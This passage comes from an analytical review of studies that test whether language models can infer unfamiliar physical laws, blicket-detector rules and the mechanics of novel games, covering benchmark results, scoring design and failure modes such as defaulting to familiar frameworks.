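Six of the 15 trials passed, three by Claude, two by GPT-5.5 and one by Gemini. Claude induced the right rules every time but lost or distorted one of them in two of its rewrites. GPT-5.5 had the right content at every stage of all five trials but failed three because its list of rules was repetitive or disconnected. On content alone, nine of the 15 trials passed. In an earlier round, the prompt did not ask for the smallest set of rules, and GPT-5.5's rules failed on organisation in all five trials. Adding a paragraph with that request reduced these failures from five to three, which suggests that the weakness was partly due to the prompt.

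Gemini failed the induction stage in four of its five trials, which Zhang attributes to its bringing F = ma back in. Its later answers do not fit that explanation well. In three of those four trials it passed the prediction stage, although it had only its own rewritten rules to work from. Among the 45 numerical predictions that the three models made in this world, Zhang found none with the wrong direction and none with the ratio that F = ma would give, which is 1.41 for the taller tower. The induction stage was stricter than the prediction stage because a set of rules failed if it omitted any of six required statements, contained a banned word or attributed the steady pace to some hidden resistance. It seems more likely that Gemini mixed familiar ideas into rules that were otherwise usable.

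Passing in this world is rather weak evidence that a model has built a new framework. The observations come close to stating the law because they give both proportions directly. A model may also have recalled the law, since the idea that force sets speed is a common mistake among physics students and a good approximation for a bacterium swimming in water. The trials do show that models can drop one of the best-known equations in physics when the evidence is plain and they have been warned that the world may be strange.

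### Aristotle's physics without his name

The second world follows Aristotle's physics. Heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, smoke and flame rise naturally, a cart stops when nobody pushes it, and the Sun and stars follow their own rules. The theory appears many times in a model's training data, nearly always with its refutation. This world therefore tests whether a model can work inside a frame that its training data presents as wrong. A pass does not count as constructing a new frame, because the model may simply recognise Aristotle's theory. Six of 15 trials passed again, this time four of GPT-5.5's, two of Claude's and none of Gemini's.

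Some of the failures were slips into modern physics. Claude called some bodies "denser" in one trial, and in another it sorted them by weight per equal volume, which is density. Other trials are less clearly failures. In one, Claude predicted that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber without air. The criterion required it to reject the chamber as impossible, since Aristotle denied that a vacuum could exist. But none of the twelve observations involves a vacuum, so a model that reasoned only from them would have no particular reason to rule one out.

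In two trials Gemini predicted that an arrow would drop the moment it left the bowstring. Zhang classes this as a leak from Newtonian physics, but in Newtonian physics the arrow would keep flying, as it does in one of the observations. Gemini had applied the invented world's rule, that motion stops when the pushing stops, to the one case where the observations contradict it. This is a reasoning error within an unfamiliar framework rather than a return to a familiar one.

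### Decay World

In the third world, every quantity an observer measures directly shrinks by 1 per cent a second. The loss has no cause and occurs at the same rate in swinging, spinning, hot and orbiting things. Three of the ten observations contain numbers. The swing of a weight on a spring falls from 10 centimetres to 3.7 in 100 seconds, the temperature of a sealed cup of water falls from 353 kelvin to 319 in 10 seconds, and the spin of a top falls from 100 radians per second to 60.5 in 50 seconds. Each pair gives the same ratio per second, about 0.99, which for the top is 0.605 to the power 1/50.

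One of the questions concerns a flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second in a vacuum. Its rate after 100 seconds should be 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 73. In real physics, it would still be turning at 200 because nothing would slow it. The most common error Zhang found gives an answer between these two. The model includes decay but applies it to energy, then calculates the requested quantity from that energy. Rotational energy depends on the square of the spin rate, so if energy falls by 1 per cent a second, the flywheel's rate after 100 seconds would be 200 × √(0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 121. The observation about the top rules this method out, because the method would leave the top at about 78 radians per second after 50 seconds instead of 60.5.

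Of the 60 numerical predictions in Decay World, 37 were correct and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. Yet none of the 15 trials passed, in good part because of the scoring. To pass, a model must get all four numerical questions right, answer a fifth question correctly and pass the first two stages. If it gets each numerical question right 62 per cent of the time, and the questions are independent, it will get all four right in about 14 per cent of trials, or two in 15. With so few trials, a score of zero is also compatible with a true pass rate of nearly one in five. The share of correct predictions is a better measure than the pass rate of how far the models had adopted the new law.

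The induction stage bears more directly on whether models build new explanatory frameworks. Claude passed it in four trials, GPT-5.5 in two and Gemini in one. In four of the eight failures, the first thing missing was the statement that a single rate governs every kind of system. The models could describe how the spring, the cup and the top each declined without concluding that one law covered them all. Only one of the eight failures came from the idea of a hidden decaying substance such as energy, which Zhang had expected to be the most common trap.

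The models' errors are partly excusable, because the rule cannot be literally true. When a top's spin rate falls by 1 per cent, the time it takes to turn once rises by about 1 per cent, and an observer can measure either. So a reasoner has to decide which quantities decay. In another question, a marble orbits a heavy sphere at a radius of 1 metre. The expected answer applies the loss to the radius, which gives 0.55 metres after 60 seconds. None of the observations gives a number for an orbit, but one describes a steel sphere that loses speed on a perfectly smooth track. Someone who applied the loss to the marble's speed and kept ordinary gravity would find its angular momentum shrinking by 1 per cent a second. The radius of a nearly circular orbit is proportional to the square of the angular momentum, so it would shrink by about 2 per cent a second, to about 0.30 metres. That answer would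 be marked wrong under Zhang's criteria. If some of the 23 wrong sizes arose in this way, they reflect a gap in the description of the world rather than a failure to set aside real physics.

### How often the models missed their own errors

Thirty of the 45 trials contained a content error in one of the first three stages. In 22 of these, the model's review reported no earlier error. This happened in 5 of the 6 trials with errors in the F = mv world, 7 of 9 in the Aristotelian world and 10 of 15 in Decay World. This matters for the hypothesis because a reasoner that never notices a fault in its account has no reason to look for a different account.

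The review was a hard test, though. Zhang lists only the model's three earlier answers as input to the review. With only those answers, the model could catch a contradiction between two stages, but it could not compare the rules with the observations, and it did not have the criteria. It would have had little chance of detecting, for example, that its rules omitted something the observations required.

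The judges were unreliable too. In the first audited round for each world, the human sided with the Claude judge in 3 of 17 disputed verdicts on Aristotle's physics and in 10 of 12 on F = mv, so neither judge was consistently better. In Decay World, which had the longest list of banned words, the GPT judge sometimes reported a banned word that the answer did not contain. The human reviewed only disputed verdicts, so any mistake both judges made remains in the results.

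### Finding altered laws by experiment

In two related studies, the model has to choose what to measure, whereas Zhang's models were given their observations. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters twelve physical laws in several ways each, for example by changing an exponent from 2 to 3. It presents each of the 108 altered laws alone, within a simple system of other, known equations, and within a complex one, which makes 324 tasks. The model chooses input values, receives the simulation's results and then submits a formula. The formula counts as correct if it has the right form, whatever the values of its physical constants.

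OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of eleven models, found 75.9 per cent of the laws. It found 90.3 per cent of the easiest laws when they were presented on their own, and 40.3 per cent of the hardest laws when they were part of complex systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 65.4 per cent overall, but found 16.7 per cent in the hardest setting. The three models that do not reason at length before answering scored below 10 per cent.

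DeepSeek-V3 found 8.9 per cent of the laws and DeepSeek-R1 found 43.4 per cent. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base network as V3 and trained it by reinforcement learning to reason at length. This comparison bears directly on the claim of an architectural gap, because different training raised the score almost fivefold while the architecture stayed the same.

When Zheng and colleagues let the models run code, GPT-4.1's score rose from 5.8 to 18.9 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50.6 to 40.9. They suspect that stronger models used the code to fit a good-enough formula early and then stopped looking for a better one, although they call their evidence for this correlational.

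These tasks require a model to find a new law within a framework it is given. In Li and colleagues' notation, the experimenters supply Σ (the variables and their meanings), and the model has to find only T. For gravitation, they tell the model from the start that the force depends on two masses and a distance. GPT-5's score is therefore good evidence that a model can search among unfamiliar laws, but it doesn't show whether a model can work out what kinds of things the laws are about.

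*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds of moving particles. The model is told at the start that the laws may differ from ours. In each of up to 16 rounds, it places test particles and receives slightly noisy records of their paths. It then submits a program that predicts motion and an explanation in words. Some worlds require only an unusual force law, but in others the model has to infer something it hasn't been told about, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension of space. To pass, its program must predict new paths with an error below 10 per cent, and its explanation must score at least nine out of ten from a judging model that uses a human-written rubric.

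| Model | Worlds passed on one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5 passed more than twenty times as many worlds on a single attempt as GPT-5.4. OpenAI does not publish enough about its models to show what caused the improvement, but such a large gain between neighbouring versions is some evidence against the view that progress on these tasks will stall.

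In one of the worlds that Claude Opus 4.7 solved, a central body attracts everything around it while space carries everything outward. Opus got full marks for describing the acceleration as −8/*r* + 0.05*r*, which combines an attraction that weakens with the distance *r* and a repulsion that grows with it. The outward motion resembles the expansion of the universe, so the model had a known idea to draw on, but nobody had told it to look for a second influence.

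One world contains 20 visible particles and ten invisible ones that also attract. Neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 proposed invisible particles in any run. Opus assumed that the visible particles pulled harder, and GPT-5.5 replaced the pulls with an imaginary trap around the centre. In one run, Opus measured an acceleration near the particles that was 6.7 times what the visible ones could produce, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic encounters. Both models tried to repair the account they had started with and did not search widely enough for another. A preference for famous explanations over new ones does not account for this mistake, because the correct explanation was famous. Le Verrier proposed unseen matter for both Uranus and Mercury, and dark matter is in every astronomy textbook.

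Another world has three kinds of particle, with strengths of 1, 3 and −2. All ten runs by the two models ended with a law in which every particle had the same strength. In two of those runs, Opus had correctly inferred from the data that the strengths differed, but then discarded the result as overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern).

Chance also played a large part. In a world where the force periodically reverses, Opus solved one run and failed another that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the model's random choices. In the successful run, it followed the particles long enough to see them oscillate. In the other, it guessed early that the force was constant, measured at shorter and shorter times, and never saw the reversal. Because Opus succeeded once, an inability to form the right idea can't explain the failure.

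Wiemann and colleagues had Opus 4.7 sort 50 failed runs, 30 of its own and 20 of GPT-5.5's, by their main cause. In 15 runs, the model had not seriously considered the right kind of law. Most of the others failed because of poor experiments, faulty code or numerical methods that broke down when particles came close together. Opus 4.7 is one of the two models under study, so the exact counts may be unreliable. If its classification is roughly right, something like frame default accounts for under a third of the failures.

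Neither of these studies nor Zhang's reports scores for people on the same tasks. A physics student with 16 rounds of noisy data might also miss the invisible particles, and might well revert to the concept of energy in Decay World.

### Results from newer models

Two studies from October 2026 include GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model much more capable than the models discussed above. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each real law with an altered version. With four observations per task and no list of candidate formulas, nine models solved an average of 58.6 per cent of the tasks on classic laws and none of the tasks on altered laws. Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar laws hinder models once the world has changed. But a model that remembers a classic law hardly needs the observations, while four observations may be too few to identify an altered law. The result shows that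 much of the success on classic laws was recall, though it is less clear how much of the failure on altered laws was frame default.

Their second collection helps to separate the two. It contains relations from papers published between April and September 2026, chosen to postdate the models' training. The models solved 21.3 per cent of these in their original form and 8.9 per cent in altered form. They could hardly have remembered the original laws, so at least some of the drop must come from altered laws being harder to guess. When GPT-6 Astra could choose its own experiments, it solved 16.7 per cent of the altered recent laws but only 1.7 per cent of the altered classic ones. A strong tendency to fall back on well-known laws would produce that difference, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

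These scores are much lower than GPT-5's 75.9 per cent on altered classic laws, but the two are not comparable because Zheng and colleagues ignored the values of constants, while Zhao and colleagues required the exact formula as well as accurate predictions from it. In a related benchmark, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), AI agents often proposed several candidate laws and then failed to submit the best of them. That supports Sutton's view that evaluating ideas is harder for these systems than producing them.

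In all these experiments, researchers tell the model to find a law, but a scientist often has to notice first that something is odd. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts models in a simulated room of balls and boxes and tells them only to explore. Each of the 14 scenes has one altered law. In one scene, a force drives a red ball north, and any push on an object suspends that force for a while. GPT-6 Astra saw the red ball start moving again by itself, postponed its planned collision test and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its plan.

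Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7 per cent of its runs. The other eleven models never did both, though Claude Opus 5 named the right law in 16.7 per cent of runs without adequate evidence. Astra's rate was 4.8 per cent when it could not build its own apparatus, and 28.6 per cent when the prompt stated the task, warned that laws might be altered and gave a clue. The weights were the same throughout, so the sixfold difference came from the harness and the prompt. Raising the turn limit did not help, because Astra stopped after about 40 turns whether the limit was 100 or 500.

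Yang and colleagues also included a room with ordinary physics. The judge rejected 36.1 per cent of the models' reports on this room because they either claimed an altered law that did not exist or explained ordinary events without enough evidence. One DeepSeek model concluded that a decorative grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor, but the ball had already been moving before each push. A test that counted only the new laws a model missed would give a high score to a model that reported new laws everywhere.

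## Experiments on giving up a hypothesis that stops working

In most of these invented worlds the laws never changed, so a model didn't have to abandon an explanation that had been working. Astronomers had to do so when an unseen planet failed to explain Mercury's orbit, because the same kind of explanation had just led them to Neptune. Researchers have adapted a device from child psychology to test whether language models can give up a rule that used to work.

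### The blicket detector

A blicket detector is a box that lights up when somebody puts the right objects, called blickets, on it. In experiments, a child has to work out which objects are blickets. The box's rule is usually either disjunctive, meaning any one blicket lights it, or conjunctive, meaning all the blickets have to be on it together. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, compare the disjunctive rule to a burglar alarm that either an intruder or the wind can set off, and the conjunctive rule to a heart attack that requires both high cholesterol and a genetic susceptibility.

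A player therefore has to form two beliefs, one about which objects are blickets and one about what kind of rule the box follows. The second belief is an overhypothesis, and it still applies when the experimenter brings out new objects. Suppose object D does nothing alone, D and F together light the box, and nobody has tried F alone. If one blicket is enough to light the box, only F is a blicket, but if it takes two, both are. Four-year-olds who have already seen the box respond only to combinations tend to conclude that D is a blicket. Adults who have seen the same evidence tend to keep assuming that one blicket is enough.

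When GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models this test as a text game, most of the models answered like the adults. In the main experiment, models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could move four or eight objects on and off the box up to 32 times, and then had to say which were blickets. Two of the objects were blickets. The models did worse on conjunctive rules than on disjunctive ones across model families and prompts, and worst with eight objects.

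The conjunctive rule is not inherently harder to find. Eight objects and two kinds of rule give 2⁹, or 512, hypotheses, and a program that always chose the most informative move found the right one every time, in about as many moves under either rule. Taking objects off a full box reveals a conjunctive rule just as putting them on an empty box reveals a disjunctive one. But the models began with most objects on the floor, where a player who tries them one at a time sees nothing happen under a conjunctive rule. Poor exploration was only part of the problem. The models improved when given the program's observations instead of their own, but all except DeepSeek-R1 still made a fair number of mistakes, and GPT-4o still did worse on the conjunctive rule.

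In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children explored about equally under both kinds of rule, taking an average of 12.45 actions when the rule was conjunctive and 12.39 when it was disjunctive. GX-Chen and colleagues' models, by contrast, explored less when the rule was disjunctive.

GX-Chen and colleagues then closed the gap without retraining the models. Their harness prompted the model to propose many hypotheses before it acted, discarded duplicates and treated the rest as equally likely. The model then chose the moves that would eliminate the most hypotheses. With enough distinct hypotheses, the models did as well on conjunctive rules as on disjunctive ones. The models could already generate the conjunctive rules but had given them too little weight. This matches the strong default in the Bayesian example, where the odds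 against the unfamiliar explanation are high but finite.

A newer study, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the default itself is weakening. In it, 102 adults and six models experimented freely with four objects. The table gives the share that identified both the kind of rule and the exact set of blickets.

| Player | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
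|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 beat the average adult on the harder rule. No model could have beaten the "top" humans on that rule, because Samiei and colleagues, who stress that even strong models remain below this group, define it as the people who got everything right.

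Their human results suggest that a low score may not reflect a lack of ability, since adults' success varied with how they got their evidence. Among adults who ran their own tests of a conjunctive rule, 69 per cent identified the blickets, compared with 45 per cent of those who only watched someone else's tests. In another group, adults proposed tests but saw the outcomes of a different person's tests, and only 12 per cent succeeded.

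### A rule that changes partway

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) changed the rule mid-game without telling the player, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they tested in three different harnesses. All four researchers work at Amigo AI, the company whose architecture they were testing. They refined both the harness and the game over a long series of runs, and they acknowledge that this may have fitted the harness to the game.

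The game has five objects, A to E. At first, A and B together light the box. After a set number of activations, usually three, that pair stops working. From then on, the box is lit by C alone in the easy version and by C, D and E together in the hard version. The agent has 75 actions and may submit its answer at any time.

The bare agent received only a description of the task, which explained the two kinds of rule but did not mention that a rule might change. The graph agent also received a state graph, which was a text repeated at every step. This text divided the work into four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. For each stage, it gave advice and listed the permitted next stages.

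The monitored agent had the graph and also four monitors. For each monitor, the researchers wrote a description of a situation, such as a rule that worked for several trials and then stopped working. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated from 0 to 10 how well the description matched recent events. If the rating was 6 or higher, the harness notified the agent that the rule appeared to have changed and added a stage for investigating the change.

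Raw scores in this game are misleading, because an agent that answers before the change is always right. When the change came after five activations, the bare agent scored 100 per cent, but it answered before the change in 47 of 50 trials. The monitored agent explored more and scored 84 per cent. Alderete and colleagues' main measure was therefore the score on trials in which the box lit up at least once after the change. They adopted this measure partway through the series, after noticing the problem.

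On the easy version, with the change after three activations, the bare agent got 87.3 per cent of all trials right and 97.5 per cent of the trials that count. The other two agents did about as well on the trials that count, so there was nothing for a harness to improve. The hard version separated them:

| Agent | Correct, all 50 trials | Correct, trials with an activation after the change | Answered with no activation after the change |
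|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 70% | 73.3% (22 of 30) | 14% |
| Graph | 68% | 93.9% (31 of 33) | 28% |
| Monitored | 90% | 95.3% (41 of 43) | 6% |

On the main measure, the monitored agent beat the bare one by 22 points, and the graph accounted for 20.6 of them. This is the basis for the paper's headline figure, that the graph accounts for 94 per cent of the gain in accuracy. The figure rests on 106 of the series' 1,085 trials, those in the middle column. The monitors' share of the gain is too small to distinguish from zero, though they did keep the agent from answering too soon.

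In all eight of its mistakes on these trials, the bare agent answered that all five objects were blickets. It had given up the old rule after noticing that A and B no longer worked, and had presumably found that all five objects together did, but it stopped before finding the new rule. With all five objects on the lit box, it could have found the answer in seven more actions by removing A and B, which would have left the box lit, and then taking C, D and E off in turn, putting C and D back after their tests. The graph included advice to compare different groupings, which addresses this weakness. However, no agent received the same advice in plain text, so the graph's structure may have mattered less than its contents.

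No agent answered with the old rule in any of the trials that count. The way the trials were sorted partly guarantees this result, so it is weaker evidence against frame default than it looks. Alderete and colleagues describe the trials in the right-hand column as ones where the agent answered before seeing any evidence of a change. But they sorted by activations, so an agent that watched A and B fail and still answered "A and B" would also fall in that column. Such cases probably exist, because adding the monitors cut the column from 28 per cent to 6, and the rule-change monitor is meant to respond only when a rule has visibly stopped working. For the bare agent, at most 7 of the 37 trials in which the rule changed could be of this kind. Frame default was therefore uncommon here, but the data don't show that it was absent. A blicket game in *Failing to Falsify* (2026) avoids this problem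 by making the model alternate guesses and tests for 45 turns, so that it cannot miss contrary evidence by stopping early.

Alderete and colleagues call the monitor's alert a necessary condition for adapting to the new rule because, in the runs they checked, it preceded every correct answer the monitored agent gave after a rule change. But the agent without a monitor also adapted in 79 of 81 trials on the easy version and 22 of 30 on the hard one.

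The designers also supplied the idea that a rule can change. They wrote it into a monitor, along with the ideas that order might matter, that the box might work by chance, and that the standard rules might be insufficient. The paper acknowledges that its experiments test whether agents can select among ready-made overhypotheses, not whether they can form new ones. The prompt had also described the kinds of rule used before and after the change. Agents answered with a rule type and a list of objects, so they never had to state that anything had changed.

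Two other conditions required a variable that the prompt had left out. In one, the order in which the agent placed the objects mattered. All three agents did very well on an early version, but the answer didn't have to include the order, so they could have succeeded without noticing it. On a later version, the bare agent scored 20 per cent and the monitored agent scored 30 per cent. With 30 trials each, that difference could easily be luck. In the other condition, the right objects lit the box only 70 per cent of the time. The bare and graph agents both scored 76.7 per cent and the monitored agent scored 73.3 per cent, although the monitor for chance went off in 77 per cent of trials.

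Knowing what kind of rule to look for was evidently not enough, and frame default cannot explain a failure that persists after the harness has specified the right frame. An agent that suspects chance still has to distinguish a blicket pair that happened to fail from one that never works. Repeating the test three times would usually be enough, since a pair that works 70 per cent of the time fails three times in a row only 2.7 per cent of the time.

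The paper concludes that the gap between AI and human causal learning is "partially architectural". By architecture it means the software around the model, which is here called the harness. The weights were the same in all three agents, so a rise from 73 to 94 per cent counts against an architectural gap in the network itself. (Harnesses also change how well models play unfamiliar games.)

### Noticing a change without explaining it

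The bare agent detected that the rule had changed more reliably than it worked out the new one. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) found the same gap in a more abstract setting. Its test, Elenchos, gives a model a formal system and a second version whose rules may have been altered. The model has to decide whether any rules changed and, if so, which ones. One of the systems is the lambda calculus, a minimal language for describing functions that computes by substituting arguments for variables. Normally, applying "take *x* and write it twice" to *a* gives *aa*. If the altered system gives *ax*, its substitution rule may replace only the first *x*, or the system may stop after one step.

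Models often recognised that a system was different but had trouble identifying what made it different. When several changes interacted, the models often found only some of them. Letting the models reason more improved their results modestly, a finding Steiglechner and colleagues call preliminary.

We should expect any reasoner to find it easier to detect a change than to identify its cause. One discrepancy proves that something has changed, but identifying the cause means ruling out everything else that could have produced it. If 30 alterations are possible, there are 435 pairs of them. The finding still bears on the hypothesis, because a model that insisted on the familiar system would not report a change, whereas these models reported one and then failed at abduction, the step of inferring the cause.

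A model's explanation may cover every fact and still be poor, because it makes a separate assumption for each one. A reasoner can keep a familiar framework this way, by adding assumptions for the facts it doesn't explain. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, measured how often models do this. They built small invented worlds out of nested categories with made-up names such as "wumpus", hid some of the facts, and asked models for hypotheses to explain a set of observations. They called a set of hypotheses weakly correct if it explained all the observations, and strongly correct if it exactly matched the hidden facts, which were also the simplest explanation.

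The paper illustrates its quality score with real animals. The hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. Deriving the observations uses each fact three times, so the average is 3. A model might keep the first two facts but replace the third with two narrower hypotheses, that rats are mammals and that squirrels are mammals, and also add that cats are hairy. It then has five hypotheses, used a total of ten times, so its average is 2. The score is the model's average divided by the average for the hidden facts, which is 2/3, or about 0.67.

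With one hidden fact and one level of categories, every model was right more than 80 per cent of the time. With several hidden facts, most models' accuracy fell from above 80 per cent to below 50 per cent when a second level was added, even though the average number of facts to find rose only from 3 to 3.5. An updated version of the study includes OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, which did much better. They often explained nearly all the observations in the simpler worlds but found the simplest explanation noticeably less often. Common errors included reversing a relation ("all mammals are cats"), ignoring the categories and offering an observation as its own explanation.

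This is a real weakness for frame construction, since a new frame is attractive because it replaces many assumptions with one. A reasoner satisfied with any explanation that fits would have kept Vulcan. Still, a model that has seen only rats and squirrels and declines to generalise to all rodents may just be cautious, which lowers its score. The models were also given the vocabulary and had to fill in facts of three standard forms, so the experiment tests the search for T within a given Σ.

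### Changing course in the middle of a problem

Models trained to reason at length sometimes write "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and try something else. If such moments were insights, they might show a model leaving a frame without being prompted. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million pieces of written reasoning on cryptic crosswords, mathematics problems and Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle. Most came from small Qwen and Llama models at various points in their training. GPT-4o judged whether the model had switched strategy in each piece.

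Switches occurred in about 6.3 per cent of cases. For the smallest model, 2.6 per cent of answers that followed a switch were right, compared with 16.4 per cent of other answers. This overstates the difference, because about five sixths of the switches occurred in Rush Hour, which this model almost never solved whether or not it switched. On mathematics, 14 per cent of answers were right after a switch and 33 per cent without one. On crosswords, the figures were 20 per cent after a switch and 10 per cent without one, but the advantage was not statistically reliable once the researchers compared attempts at the same clue.

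On mathematics, attempts in which the model changed course still did worse than other attempts at the same problem. Even this does not show that switching does harm, because a model is more likely to change course when an attempt is going badly. The data do show that the phrase "let's re-evaluate" is not evidence of insight.

The result was different when the researchers prompted the change of course themselves. They asked the smallest model each question again, adding a sentence that told it to reconsider and think step by step. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right ones became wrong. Its scores on crosswords and Rush Hour puzzles barely changed. Some of the gain may have come from more reasoning alone, but the weights had not changed, so the model had been able to solve more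 problems than its first answers suggested. The experiments used small models and problems with known methods, and switching from one method to another is a much smaller change than creating a new ontology.

### Solutions that models know but do not offer

In 300 outputs, the models in *Learned but Not Expressed* never produced a solution that worked by magic, divine intervention or unexplained coincidence when they weren't asked for one. When Toshiyuki Shigemura, the independent researcher who ran the study, asked for such solutions directly, GPT-5.2 Instant gave examples in 25 of 30 attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 26 and Gemini 3 Pro in 24.

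Shigemura found no unprompted use in 300 outputs and calculated that the true rate is unlikely to exceed 1.2 per cent. That bound applies only to his twenty prompts, which he ran five times on each of three models. They were about everyday difficulties such as a missed deadline or a quarrel, and a request for a fairy tale might have produced a wizard. He also classified all the outputs himself, counted doubtful cases as ordinary cause and effect, and added the direct requests without having registered them in advance. One of those requests was for a list of examples, and listing miracles is easier than building a story around one.

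Even so, it is a clear example of default behavior that an observer could mistake for an inability. Researchers could make the same mistake in any study where they give a model a strange case, record a conventional explanation and conclude that the model could not have given another.

The study gives less support to the view that models can construct frames. Divine intervention is among the oldest frames, and the models had met it many times in training. Shigemura could also ask for it by name, which is impossible with a frame nobody has thought of yet. The relevant prompts for finding such a frame are those that leave the answer open, like GX-Chen and colleagues' request for many different hypotheses or d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's instruction to reconsider. Both prompts improved the models' answers without changing their weights, though on problems whose solutions were of a kind the models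 already knew.

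## Unfamiliar games

The prompt in the blicket games described the kinds of rule a player might meet. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, doesn't tell the player the rules or the goal. At first the best language models scored below 1 per cent and often played an unknown game as if it were a famous one, but eight months later a model scored 100 per cent.

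### How the games work

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move, and nothing changes until the player acts. Every game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what the earlier ones taught.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) allows its games to draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the persistence of objects, basic geometry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals. The games may not contain letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also tried to avoid any likeness to existing games. To check that two of their own games differed, they looked at whether a single program could solve both and be no more than half as long as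 two separate solutions joined together. If it could, the games were probably too alike. The designers published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The hidden games are harder, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones.

The foundation says that humans can solve every game. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed on first sight. A typical person would not solve them all, though. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

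The score measures how few actions a player needs. If the median person who finished a level took *h* actions and the player took *a*, the level score is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap slightly above 100 per cent. Later levels count for more, with level 2 weighing twice as much as level 1 and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, each of which takes people 10 actions, and a model gets stuck on the fourth:

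| Level | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.67% |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 2/15 | 3.33% |
| 3 | 40 | 6.25% | 3/15 | 1.25% |
| 4 | Not finished | 0% | 4/15 | 0% |
| 5 | Not reached | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |

The model scores 11.25 per cent for this game, and its benchmark score is the average over all games. A model that finished every level of every game but took twice as many actions as people would get only 25 per cent, so a modest score may mean that a model can solve the games but uses too many actions. A score below 1 per cent is harder to explain this way, because a model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would get 6.7 per cent.

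### Unknown games taken for famous ones

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. To find out why, ARC Prize staff examined 160 recorded runs of the two models on the public games and published the results in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' written reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

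The models repeatedly interpreted the games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), Breakout (a bat, a ball and a wall of bricks) and several others. For example, the game ls20 is about key combinations, but GPT-5.5 took it for Breakout and scored zero. The model based a theory of the whole game on a likeness in one part of the screen, then spent its moves testing ideas drawn from that theory. This is an almost pure case of frame default, because the model could have found evidence against Breakout by pressing a key.

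A more common failure was to learn what individual actions did without working out how to combine them. In the game cd82, the player has a container of paint and has to reproduce a target pattern shown at the top left of the screen. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth, that another poured or dipped paint. The container's orientation determines where the paint goes, so the player should turn it first, then dip, and repeat until the result matches the target. Opus never made that connection, and it scored zero.

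On cd82, Opus made correct observations but did not combine them into an account of what the game was about. The foundation calls this pattern "True Local Effect, False World Model" and found it more often than any other. Opus failed to construct a frame, even though no familiar game had misled it. GPT-5.5's failure on the same game is frame default, because it settled on falling-sand simulations and Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colour across a board.

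The analysis also describes levels that a model won without understanding them. On ka59, Opus finished level 1 in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleported its character. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them until the run ended. It was relying on an explanation that had worked before, though one it had made up itself a few dozen moves earlier. A monitor like the ones Alderete and colleagues added to their agent might have caught this mistake.

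In two games, GPT-5.5 thought of the right explanation but failed to commit to it, which weakens the case that the models could not have thought of the right frame. On ka59, it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character the player could switch to, but it never acted on this. On ar25, a game about reflections, it named the mirror effect and then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus, by contrast, tended to commit early to a wrong explanation.

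The method may also partly explain the long list of famous games. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard tests, so the foundation studied it in a separate mode designed to make the model describe how it was interpreting the game. Anyone asked what an unfamiliar game is like will probably name one they know. The foundation did not publish what its human testers were thinking, so we don't know how often they also thought of familiar games such as Tetris.

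### From under 1 per cent to 100

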